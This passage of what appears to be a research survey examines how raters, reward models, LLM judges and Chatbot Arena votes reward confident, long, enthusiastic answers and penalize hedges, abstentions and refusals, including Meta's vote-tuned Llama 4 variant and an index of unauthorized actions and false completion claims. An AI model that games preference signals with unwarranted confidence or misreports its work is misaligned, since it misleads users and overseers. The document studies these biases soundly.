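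But a rater who judges accuracy by tone will miss most errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, using the amount of hedging to pick the wrong one worked only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no correlation (0.064) between how assertive a model's text sounds and the model's internal certainty.

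### Confident wording hides errors

A rater can give credit for a hedge on a wrong answer only if they notice that the answer is wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how often raters notice wrong answers. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English, then corrected the results by hand. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress.

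They collected judgments from 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, and two language models. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, which measure strength on the scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
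| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Correct but ungrammatical | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Wu and Aji's main finding is that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Crowd judges did this even when the errors were major. Among these judges, a fully correct answer had an expected score of only 59% against one with several major errors, compared with 83% among experts and 97% with GPT-4 as the judge. Experts rated answers with major errors below both short and ungrammatical ones, but they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4 rated ungrammatical answers below those with major errors.

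The study didn't test hedges, but it suggests that crowd workers would have trouble rewarding a hedge on a wrong answer, since they often don't notice the error. The preference for longer answers would also count against "I don't know", which is usually short.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone by instructing five models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. They hid the instruction from the raters. One group of crowd workers marked errors, and another rated overall quality. The authors checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

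| Style of response | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors and the crowd ranked the styles in opposite orders by number of errors. The authors found the most errors in the assertive responses, where the crowd found the fewest. The crowd reported more than half as many errors as the authors did in the cautious responses, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

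The authors' sample was about 60 responses per style, so their percentages are based on few errors, and they say they weren't strictly unbiased judges. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they differed in content as well as tone. That matters for the quality ratings, where cautious responses came last and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality. It matters less for the missed errors, since both groups judged the same kinds of response.

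### Reward models and the same answer with a hedge

Reward models are easier to test than people because a researcher can score the same answer thousands of times with different wording. Zhou and colleagues gave OpenAssistant's reward model questions about countries' capitals, with replies built from 30 common phrases. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and replies that expressed uncertainty scored −1.86.

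If these scores work as strengths in the voting formula, a plain reply would beat a weakened one 99.7% of the time. In the data used to train this reward model, the corresponding figure was 52% to 55%. One likely reason is that a hedge makes up much of a one-line reply but very little of a long text. Some weakeners on the list, such as "I don't know, maybe it's", are also close to abstaining.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested confidence stated in numbers instead of phrases. They took responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) above the copy with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the response was good or bad. Chatbots trained with human feedback also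 stated higher confidence than the same models before that training, with most of their confidence scores near the top of the scale.

This is consistent with the finding that raters don't prefer added certainty. Leng and colleagues compared high confidence with low confidence, and OpenAssistant's reward model also scored strengthened replies above weakened ones. Neither result means that adding certainty makes a plain answer more attractive.

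Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *One Bias After Another*. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions with known answers. They think a capable reward model should rank plain and hedged answers in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec does, so a wrong answer should score better with a hedge than without one.

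They tested four recent reward models and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used. The table's first column shows how much less often each model picked the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged. The second shows the same drop after a correction described below. The third shows how often, before the correction, hedging a wrong answer raised its score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

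| Reward model | Penalty (points) | Penalty after correction | Hedge helps a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 2.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 6.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 28.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 2.4% |

The last column is the most worrying, because a good reward model would score near 100% there. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward-model ranking at the time, almost always scored a wrong answer higher when it had no hedge. On grade-school mathematics, a hedged correct answer beat a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The only exception among the recent models was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where the hedged version of a wrong answer won 62.6% of the time.

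So the penalty hasn't shrunk in newer reward models. The OpenAssistant model's smaller figure doesn't show that the penalty has grown either, because that model does little better than chance on these questions and had little accuracy to lose. Developers have curated their training data to stop reward models from favoring long answers, and several recent models now overcorrect and penalize them, but there is no sign of a similar correction for the hedge penalty.

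Both teams also propose repairs. Leng and colleagues trained an existing reward model further on pairs of responses with confidence scores attached. This taught it to score a chosen response higher when the attached confidence was high, and a rejected response higher when the confidence was low. On school mathematics problems, a Llama3-8B chatbot trained with the repaired reward model had a calibration error 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than one trained in the standard way. The method needs no new labels, but it assumes that the chosen response is correct, so if raters chose a confident falsehood, the repaired model learns to reward confidence in it.

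Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal activity instead. They averaged this activity over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. This brought the average penalty close to zero and left accuracy on a general test of reward models at 70.1%.

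Removing the component also tied the preference for plain answers more closely to accuracy. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had favored the plain version of a correct answer more than 98% of the time, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time when it ranked them correctly and 34% of the time when it didn't. Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so it isn't known whether such a chatbot would hedge more usefully.

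### Language models as judges

Developers and researchers also ask language models to grade or compare answers, which is faster and cheaper than using people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges on answers that people had already checked for correctness. The researchers added common strengtheners or weakeners from Zhou and colleagues' list to these answers without changing their content.

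In one task, the judge model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and assessed whether the candidate was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct answers written by GPT-4, but only 73.7% after the researchers added weakeners (phrases that express uncertainty). The acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% for the small model Llama-3-8B, and from 94.8% to 91.8% for the larger Llama-3-70B. For GPT-4-turbo, it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

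Some of this may come from judges mistaking hedged answers for abstentions. One of the weakened answers begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer. A judge that reads only that opening would treat the response as an abstention.

In a second task, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response. Most judges again favored plain responses over strengthened ones and strengthened ones over weakened ones, the same order as in the OpenAssistant reward model. GPT-4o was much less affected in this task. When only the correct response contained a weakener, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, while Llama-3-70B's fell from 88.5% to 72.0%.

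The effect can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's responses, it won only 22.8%. A developer using this judge could pick the worse model because the better one expressed doubt.

Recent reward models still penalize hedging heavily, even though they have become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to hedging, which suggests that the problem may fade as models improve, but all five judges are now old.

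### What the design of the rating task changes

People given the right answer hardly react to hedges when judging correctness. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, nine people, three for each version, judged whether 100 answers were correct, with a reference answer beside each one. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for strengthened ones and 87.0% for weakened (hedged) ones. The sample is small, and the raters were not asked which of two answers was better. A rater with the reference answer might still vote for the plainer of two correct replies, and should under OpenAI's order of preference.

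Telling raters to look things up is much less effective. Hosking and colleagues gave crowd workers written instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most errors in assertive responses. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and the median pay across the study's tasks was just over £13 an hour. If the error task paid at about that rate, they spent less than three minutes on each pair, with seven kinds of error to look for. Paying per item gives raters a reason to hurry, so they probably need enough time and pay to follow a fact-checking instruction.

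Expert raters catch more errors, as the Elo ratings from Wu and Aji show, but they cost more and still miss some. Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which helped GPT-4 a good deal. In its overall ratings, answers with several minor errors beat short correct ones, 1206 to 1096, but on accuracy alone the short correct answers led 1158 to 993. The change did little for the crowd, because a separate accuracy score only helps if the rater can judge accuracy. In the crowd's accuracy ratings, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major errors scored 955.

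What raters are asked first also affects their scores. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed the errors on a checklist more closely when raters went through the checklist first than when they never saw it. A checklist could therefore draw attention to unjustified confidence. It could also lower the scores of answers that abstain, because the checklist in this study counts refusing a reasonable request as an error and has no separate category for "I don't know". Refusals lowered overall scores more than any other error on the list, even among raters who hadn't seen it.

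Another option is to let raters say that they can't tell. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that adding an "I don't know" option to opinion surveys changes the results dramatically, because people otherwise answer without having a view. Raters who must choose between two answers they can't check are in a similar position, and tone is one of the few things they can judge. Decisions about whose votes to keep can also matter a great deal. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't study hedges, but they found that removing the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

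Raters can agree with one another and still share a bias. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a newer dataset of more than 40,000 human comparisons, reports very high agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect). Its creators credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of items on which raters disagreed strongly. None of these steps would remove a dislike of hedges that all the raters shared. Running Zhou and colleagues' search patterns over such a dataset would be an easy first check, of a kind they recommend for preference data in general. They also suggest training raters to recognize the bias and adding more examples of hedged text, but they warn that simply swapping the labels on existing pairs could introduce new biases.

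Instructing raters to favor hedges in general would cause a different problem. Under OpenAI's order of preference, a fair rater shown a hedged and an unhedged version of each answer would pick the hedged one about as often as the answers are wrong. A reward that always favored hedging would teach models to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a safeguard against this. It allows hedges in proportion to the length of the description and cuts the reward by about 10% for each one beyond that, so five extra hedges lower the reward by about 39%. The safeguard counts hedging phrases without checking whether the doubt is justified, so it can also penalize honest hedges.

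## Length, formatting and tone in Chatbot Arena rankings

Most of the raters discussed so far worked for pay, but Chatbot Arena relies on volunteers. Anyone can type a prompt on its website, read replies from two models, and vote for the better one or call it a tie. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. The project started at UC Berkeley in 2023, and a company called Arena now runs it. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores.

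Long, neatly formatted replies win more votes on Chatbot Arena, and since 2024 its operators have published rankings that correct for this. The size of the correction gives some idea of how much votes depend on length and formatting. The correction doesn't cover hedges or abstentions, so their effect on the ranking is much harder to establish.

### The ranking formula with and without style

Arena calculates its scores with the voting formula given earlier, called the Bradley-Terry model. The formula only includes the two models' strengths, a and b, so anything that wins votes counts as strength. A model with more accurate replies could get the same score as one with merely longer replies.

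LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post from the group that then ran the site, added four terms for style, so that the first model wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + 0.249T + 0.031S + 0.024H + 0.019B)).

T measures how much longer the first reply is than the second, in tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). S, H and B compare the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages in the same way. The fitting procedure estimates the four coefficients and the strengths together from the same votes. Each strength is then an estimate of how a model would do if its replies were as long and as heavily formatted as its opponent's.

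LMSYS uses relative measures. For length, it divides the difference between the two replies' token counts by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. It then rescales the results so that the coefficients are comparable.

For example, suppose two equally strong models write replies of 400 and 200 tokens. The relative difference in length is 200/600, or one third. If one third equals one unit after rescaling (a made-up value for illustration), the longer reply wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), which is 56% instead of 50%. To have an even chance of winning, the model with the shorter reply would have to be stronger by 0.249, or about 43 points on the Elo scale.

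With style control, the formula predicts that the longer reply will win 56% of these votes. The model that wrote it gets a higher strength estimate only if it wins more often than that.

### Which models fell and which rose

LMSYS fitted the formula three times, with different sets of style terms. The table gives the coefficients.

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
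| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. Adding the formatting terms to the formula hardly changes it, but adding length reduces the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters. This is probably because long replies tend to contain more lists and headers, so formatting partly stands in for length when length is left out.

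The next table shows how the overall ranks of some well-known models changed. Ties are common, so several models can share a rank.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
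| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Style explains a good part of why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low, which many users had wondered about. Before the correction for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterwards, GPT-4o mini was seven places behind it and Grok-2 mini fourteen. The changes were similar on a subset of hard prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

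Length affects the average vote most, but formatting, or the lack of it, can affect a particular model's rank more. Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, compared with two for length alone.

### Whether length stands in for quality

These results don't prove that voters like length for its own sake. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational, so something it didn't measure may make replies both longer and better. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where a reply that works through the steps is longer than a bare answer and also more likely to be right. A voter who prefers the worked solution is behaving sensibly, but the formula would count part of that preference as an effect of length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could separate the effect of length from that of quality.

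Liu (2026) tried to separate the effects of style and model strength using 98,000 existing Arena votes and 11 features of the text, such as word count, bold passages and sentence length. Given one winning and one losing reply at random, a formula based only on these features ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time. For votes between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, this figure dropped to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count was 76% smaller than in mismatched pairs. So much of the apparent advantage of long replies came from stronger models writing more.

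The 58.5% figure isn't far above chance, so Liu goes too far in concluding that at the top of the ranking the Arena "has become a beauty pageant". Liu also notes that style predicted these close votes better than the models' overall win rates did, but the comparison is unfair because Liu had picked pairs with nearly equal win rates. Two equally strong models also don't write equally good replies to every prompt, so the longer reply may still be the more complete one.

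Voters also seem to reward accuracy. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, using 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from June to August 2024, and compared its judgments with the votes. Their measure, "strength", is roughly the share of pairs in which the reply with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost. Strength was highest for structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). The correctness figure depends on Gemini's ability to spot errors, so it may partly reflect how correct a reply sounds.

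### Emoji and tone

In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation into five categories, from very negative to very positive, and added terms for tone and the number of emoji to the ranking formula. With these terms included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

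Voters tended to prefer enthusiastic replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative, and even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this last result comes from users who ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and then vote for a chatbot that plays along.

Arena's classifier counted a tone as neutral if it was calm, factual and straightforward, with little emotion. An expert who says plainly what is known and what isn't would usually sound like that. But the win rates compare replies from different models to different kinds of prompt, and a request for a joke calls for a different tone than a tax question. Arena also warns that positive tone may go together with better answers. So the 64% win rate doesn't mean that adding cheerfulness to a neutral answer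 would win it 64% of its votes.

### What Arena corrects for today

Arena's text leaderboard now applies style control by default. This follows from an August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, where Arena announced that the search leaderboard would return to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style works differently there than in ordinary chat. In its 2025 post on tone, Arena said it would soon add the tone correction to all categories, but its *FAQ* mentions only style control.

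Arena's operators have since found other biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-on-one chats into contests between two models. In these contests, voters favored the reply on the left and replies from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula. It also removes votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

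Arena can calculate each of these corrections without knowing whether a reply was right, because a program can count tokens or record which side a reply appeared on. Judging whether a confident tone was justified would require an answer key, which most prompts on the site don't have.

Arena has started to measure some kinds of honesty without votes. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, uses records of models carrying out tasks for users to count failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and claims that unfinished work is done. The index is separate from the text ranking, which still depends on votes.

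### Corrections on other leaderboards

AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge, instead of human voters, to compare each model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model. A model could raise its score just by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which LMSYS cites as a precedent for Arena's much like it. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a formula predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and the corrected win rate leaves out the effect of length.

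The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, even though Arena's own ranking still rewarded length at the time. This is probably because the automatic judge favored long replies even more than people did. Findeis and colleagues found a similar difference in MultiPref, a dataset in which people and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among other raters and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo.

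Scores corrected for length can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long the researchers told it to make its replies.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes from people using the company's chat application. The application occasionally offers the user a second reply from another model and asks which is better. Scale AI corrects the ranking for length, formatting and loading time. Before any correction, a reply that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. With all three corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth place and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

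Surprisingly, users preferred replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, though an unmeasured factor could be responsible. If so, voters treat visible effort as evidence of quality when they can't judge quality directly, and they would see very little effort in an immediate, one-line "I don't know".

### Picking and training models to win votes

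Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, but the version on Chatbot Arena was a different one, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that this version was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the released model to the site. Press reports that month ranked the experimental version second and the released one about 32nd.

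Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the prompts from those published contests and compared its replies with the experimental version's. They used the same measure as before, here the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of a trait minus the share in which it showed less.

| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
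| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| Admits its own limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |

The version that did so well in the votes was longer, more heavily formatted and more enthusiastic in nearly every pair. The difference in admitting uncertainty was tiny, but the strength measure is also close to zero when few replies from either version express doubt, so this result doesn't mean that the two versions were equally candid.

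In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. Arena let developers test such models under code names and didn't publish the scores of any they chose not to release. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates the published scores, since a developer can pick whichever version happened to do best. Several of them work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

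*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test in which the same model was submitted to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but the paper's argument is that developers can benefit from such noise by keeping the higher score.

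The main dispute is over how much testing several versions of a model raises its score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. The error ranges of the two identical copies, about 21 points either way, imply a standard error of about 11 points. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical models would then score about 22 points too high until new votes corrected it. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy of April 2026, Arena marks the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release.

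Private testing also has an effect that new votes can't remove. If one version scores higher because voters really prefer its tone, it will keep scoring higher. Arena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models, but that depends on voters preferring a version for good reasons. If they slightly favor confident replies, a developer who tries 27 versions and releases the winner will tend to release a more confident one, even if nobody intends it.

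Developers can also train on Arena data. Singh and colleagues trained models on different proportions of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge. Raising the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a separate test with no human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two, but that figure compares existing models, and a model trained to score well with ArenaHard's judge might gain less on the Arena. The experiment shows that models learn something specific to prompts and judgments of this kind from Arena data, but not how many places a model would climb on the real leaderboard.

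Under its policy, Arena still lets developers test several versions of a model privately and shares conversations from those tests with them. Style control weakens the incentive to make answers longer, because extra length now raises a score only if it wins more votes than the formula predicts. Developers can still gain from anything the formula leaves out, including a confident tone.

### Hedges and abstentions in Arena votes

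In 2024, LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a possible style term but didn't include them. Hedging words would be just as easy to count, but no analysis of the released votes seems to report how they affect votes. Liu's analysis comes closest. One of its 11 features is a hedging score, but the write-up doesn't discuss its result. Liu has published the code, so that result may be easy to get.

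The best available evidence is from Findeis and colleagues. In their sample of Arena votes, making more confident statements had a strength of 0.10, and admitting more of one's own limits or uncertainty had one of −0.05. Voters leaned toward confident replies, as did the raters and reward models discussed earlier.

The −0.05 is hard to convert to a win rate, because the win rate depends on how often Gemini rated one reply as admitting more doubt than the other. If it did so in half of the pairs, the reply that admitted more doubt won about 45% of those pairs. If it did so in a fifth of them, that reply won 37.5%.

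The figure is also an imprecise measure of hedging. It covers disclaimers such as "As an AI, I can't give medical advice" as well as "I think it's in October", and Findeis and colleagues didn't adjust it for length, correctness or the strength of the models. They stress that a trait can correlate with losing without being what voters disliked. Refusals probably account for some of the overlap, and the next section covers how voters treat them.

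The length coefficient alone implies a handicap for abstentions. If a 10-token "I don't know" is compared with a 200-token answer from an equally strong model, the relative difference in length is −0.90, or −2.7 units on the scale of the earlier example. Multiplying by the coefficient of 0.249 gives −0.68, and the formula predicts that the abstention wins 34% of such votes. The unit of a third was invented for that example, but a unit of 0.25 or 0.4 would still give a figure between 29% and 36%. LMSYS fitted the coefficient mostly to ordinary replies, so applying it to such an extreme case is speculative.

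Style control removes the part of the penalty that comes from brevity. The formula predicts that the short reply will lose about two votes in three, so an abstention that wins 40% of its contests would raise the model's score. Without the correction, the same record would lower it. If voters also mark down an abstention because it doesn't answer the question, that part of the penalty remains in full.

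A longer abstention might do better in the raw vote if it included an explanation of why the date is hard to find and a suggestion of where to look. Voters can reasonably prefer this to a bare "I don't know" because it helps the user continue the search. Preferring detailed answers is often reasonable too, since a worked solution lets the reader check the steps.

This supports a broader objection to style control, which is that it leaves something users care about out of the ranking. A well-organized answer, for example, is easier to use than a wall of text. LMSYS largely accepts this objection. In its post, it writes that people care about how a model says something as well as what it says, and it presents style control as a way to see the two effects separately.

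The objection is convincing for formatting, because voters can see what they are getting. It is weaker for confidence, because people who like confident answers usually want the confidence to be justified, and they can't tell from the wording whether it is. If they later learn that the confident reply they voted for was wrong, they may no longer prefer it.

A hedging term that ignored correctness would overcorrect, because hedged answers are more often wrong and deserve to lose some votes. To measure the unfair part of the penalty, Arena could run the paired test described earlier, with and without a hedge, on prompts with known answers. This would be a small version of the randomized trials LMSYS had in mind for length.

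## How voters and users respond to refusals and expressed doubt

Arena doesn't publish a figure for how abstentions do in its votes, but Stefan Pasch has used the site's data to calculate one for refusals. Voters penalize refusals heavily, even when the model says it lacks the information it needs. However, in one experiment where people made decisions with a model's help, expressions of doubt made them less keen to use the system, but their decisions were more often right.

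### Refusals in Arena votes

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 pairs of replies, each pair from a conversation with a single prompt. He sorted the replies by why the model held back and whether it attempted the task anyway. He calls a refusal ethical if it cites law, morality or safety, as when a model won't explain how to hack a computer, and technical if it cites the model's own limits. His example of a technical refusal is a model replying that it has no access to real-time data when asked for the current gold price.

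A disclaimer is a reply that mentions a limit but still attempts the task. In one technical disclaimer, a model says it can't be sure of Real Madrid's weekend lineup and then suggests one. That reply is a hedge as this report uses the term.

Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the hand-labeled replies he held back for testing. He counted replies that gave both ethical and technical reasons as ethical, which helps keep policy refusals out of the technical group.

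| Kind of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

The useful evidence about abstention comes mainly from the technical refusals, because a voter who marks down an ethical refusal may be objecting to the rule or to being lectured. Pooling both kinds would give a win rate of about 12% and make the penalty for not knowing look larger than it is. The technical group includes both tasks the model had no tools for and questions about current events that a model with web search could now answer.

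Technical refusals scored about 35%, counting a tie as half a win. Brevity explains little of the penalty in Pasch's analysis. Technical refusals had a win rate 20 percentage points lower than ordinary replies, and 21 points lower after he adjusted for length, the models involved and how closely the reply's wording matched the prompt. This suggests that Arena's style control would leave most of the penalty in place. The adjusted gap for technical disclaimers was 10 points.

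Longer technical refusals did no better than short ones, so explaining at length why the model can't answer may not win many votes. But the estimate is imprecise, and Pasch didn't separate useful explanations from padding. Technical refusals that stayed closer to the wording of the prompt did slightly better.

Pasch had no answer key, so the votes don't show how often the replies that beat technical refusals gave a real gold price rather than an invented one.

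### The same pairs judged by models

Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) repeats the comparison with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B as judges. The table gives the change in win rate for each kind of refusal, in percentage points, after adjusting for the reply's length and its similarity to the prompt. The voters' figure for ethical refusals is smaller than the 37 points in the first study because this analysis doesn't adjust for which models wrote the replies.

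| Judge | Ethical refusal | Technical refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | −32 | −20 |
| GPT-4o | −12 | −20 |
| Llama 3 70B | −23 | −29 |

Both models penalized ethical refusals less than human voters did. Pasch suspects this is because developers train their models to treat such refusals as good behavior. Neither model penalized technical refusals less than the voters did, and Llama penalized them more. Replacing human voters with these models would therefore reduce the penalty for ethical refusals but keep or increase the penalty for admitting a limit.

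The difference for ethical refusals looks even larger in the raw win rates, which were 8% with voters and 31% with GPT-4o. This is partly because voters declared ties far more often than the models did.

### Satisfaction with false answers

The Arena data can't distinguish false answers from true ones, but a more recent experiment did. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, including some that were false on the researchers' instructions. Four of the five groups also saw the refusal "I'm unable to answer that question" for either two or four of the 18 questions.

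Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, false answers scored about 0.75 points below correct ones and, by a rough calculation, about 1.6 points above refusals.

Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. But the participants didn't recognize most of the false answers as false. On average, they rated these answers about 3.1 for accuracy, close to the middle of the scale, compared with about 3.9 for correct answers. The result therefore doesn't show that people would choose an answer they knew to be wrong over no answer.

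A bare "I'm unable to answer" could also be a policy refusal. For two groups, the researchers made the abstention clear by adding that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. This explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 among participants who saw two of them, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 among those who saw four, and the smaller increase could be chance.

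Nahar and colleagues found no sign that declining some questions makes an assistant seem more careful or leads people to trust its other answers more. Participants rated the remaining answers as equally accurate whether or not the system ever refused.

The refusals in this experiment replaced correct and false answers alike, but replacing only false answers would still have lowered the ratings. If an assistant gave nine correct and nine false answers, then replaced two of the false ones with explained abstentions, the averages above imply that its mean satisfaction would fall by about 0.12 points, even though it told fewer falsehoods. The raters didn't have to act on the answers or learn which ones were false, and the same is usually true of people casting preference votes.

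### Doubt and the user's decision

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured how people responded to hedged answers. Each of the 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and made minor edits. Exactly half of the answers were wrong.

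One group saw only answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The rest of each answer stayed the same. A fourth group worked without the AI.

| Measure | No AI | Plain | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
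| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
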